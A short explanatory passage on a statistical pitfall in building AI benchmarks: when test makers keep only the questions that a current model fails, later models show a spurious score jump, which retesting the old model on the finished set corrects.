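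A new test can produce a jump without any improvement in the models if its makers choose questions that current models get wrong. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each candidate question correctly, and the makers keep only the ones it fails. Its recorded score on the finished test is 0%, but it would average 30% on a second attempt, and so would an equally good new model. On 1,000 questions, a rise from 0% to 30% would survive any correction for multiple testing. To avoid this, the makers need to retest the old model on the finished set before comparing it with a new one.
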